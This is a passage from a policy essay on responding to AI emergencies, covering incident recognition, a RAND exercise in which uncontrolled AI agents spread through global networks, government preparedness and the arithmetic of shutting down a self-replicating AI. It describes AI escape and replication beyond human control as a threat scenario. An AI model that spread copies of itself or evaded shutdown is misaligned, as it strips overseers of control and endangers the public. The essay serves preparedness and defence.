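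An emergency may be difficult to recognise even with clear thresholds. Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues (2022), in *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents*, point out that a major cyber incident can look like an ordinary one at first. Companies deal with failed logins, stolen passwords and crashed servers all the time. If each of these triggered an emergency response, people would soon ignore the alarms.

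The next problem is working out who is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four exercises in which groups played senior American officials facing a massive cyberattack. At first nobody knew who was behind it. About a week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were spreading through computer networks around the world.

The participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and some of those responses were incompatible. For example, the United States might need China's help to contain a rogue AI, but would be unlikely to get it after retaliating against China for the attack. Waiting a week for proof would avoid that mistake, but a failure that doubled every day would be 128 times as large by then. Officials could reduce the harm from waiting by starting with measures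 that make sense whoever is responsible, such as isolating infected networks and moving essential services to backups.

Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread so far. They wanted a plan for identifying compromised systems, tracking them and shutting them down, and said the United States had neither such a plan nor the means to carry it out. RAND designed the scenario to be difficult. The exercises show where experienced people expected to lose time, but not how likely such an attack is.

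Some governments have started to prepare. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. In the United States, The Future Society, a policy organisation, says that no federal plan covers what happens when an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold. California, New York and the European Union have rules on reporting AI incidents, but reporting only shortens the time it takes to detect an incident, and someone still has to respond.

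International agreements, like national plans, can save time. Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that international bodies should have protocols they can activate without waiting for governments to negotiate. It suggests extending arrangements for financial crises to cover shocks caused by AI.

### What a shutdown would require

Many plans eventually depend on turning the AI off. A company that runs a model only on its own computers can do this itself, though it may miss something, as OpenAI did at first after the attack on Hugging Face. Once copies are running elsewhere, responders need to find them and have the authority to stop them. The Future Society says no American agency can verify where the most powerful AI chips are or what is running on them.

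The shutdown also has to be nearly complete. Suppose responders stop 99% of the copies of a spreading AI system and the remaining 1% double every six hours. The system is back to its original size in about 40 hours, or in less than a week if it doubles once a day. This assumes the surviving copies can find new computers as easily as before, and responders could use the time to make that harder. But a single shutdown is unlikely to be enough against a system that can spread.

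People also have to be willing to accept the cost of a shutdown. Imagine that shutting down an AI system used by hospitals, banks and power companies would cost $1 billion, while a loss of control would cost $50 billion if nobody stopped it. On average, a shutdown is worthwhile if the alarm has more than a 2% chance of being real. At 2%, 49 out of 50 shutdowns would be unnecessary. Few officials could order many unnecessary shutdowns and keep their jobs, so they would probably wait for stronger evidence while the failure grew.

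Suppose the same organisations had backups and trained staff, which reduced the cost of a shutdown to $100 million. It would then be worth acting on a 0.2% chance. Backups therefore shorten the response time as well as limiting damage, because it becomes worth acting on weaker evidence. Jackson (2026) argues more broadly for such resilience in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, since damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life.

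Gruetzemacher separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. People can still escalate their response to the first kind as the danger becomes clearer. No shutdown plan helps with the second kind, so the only useful measures are the ones people took beforehand, such as limiting which systems an AI could attack.
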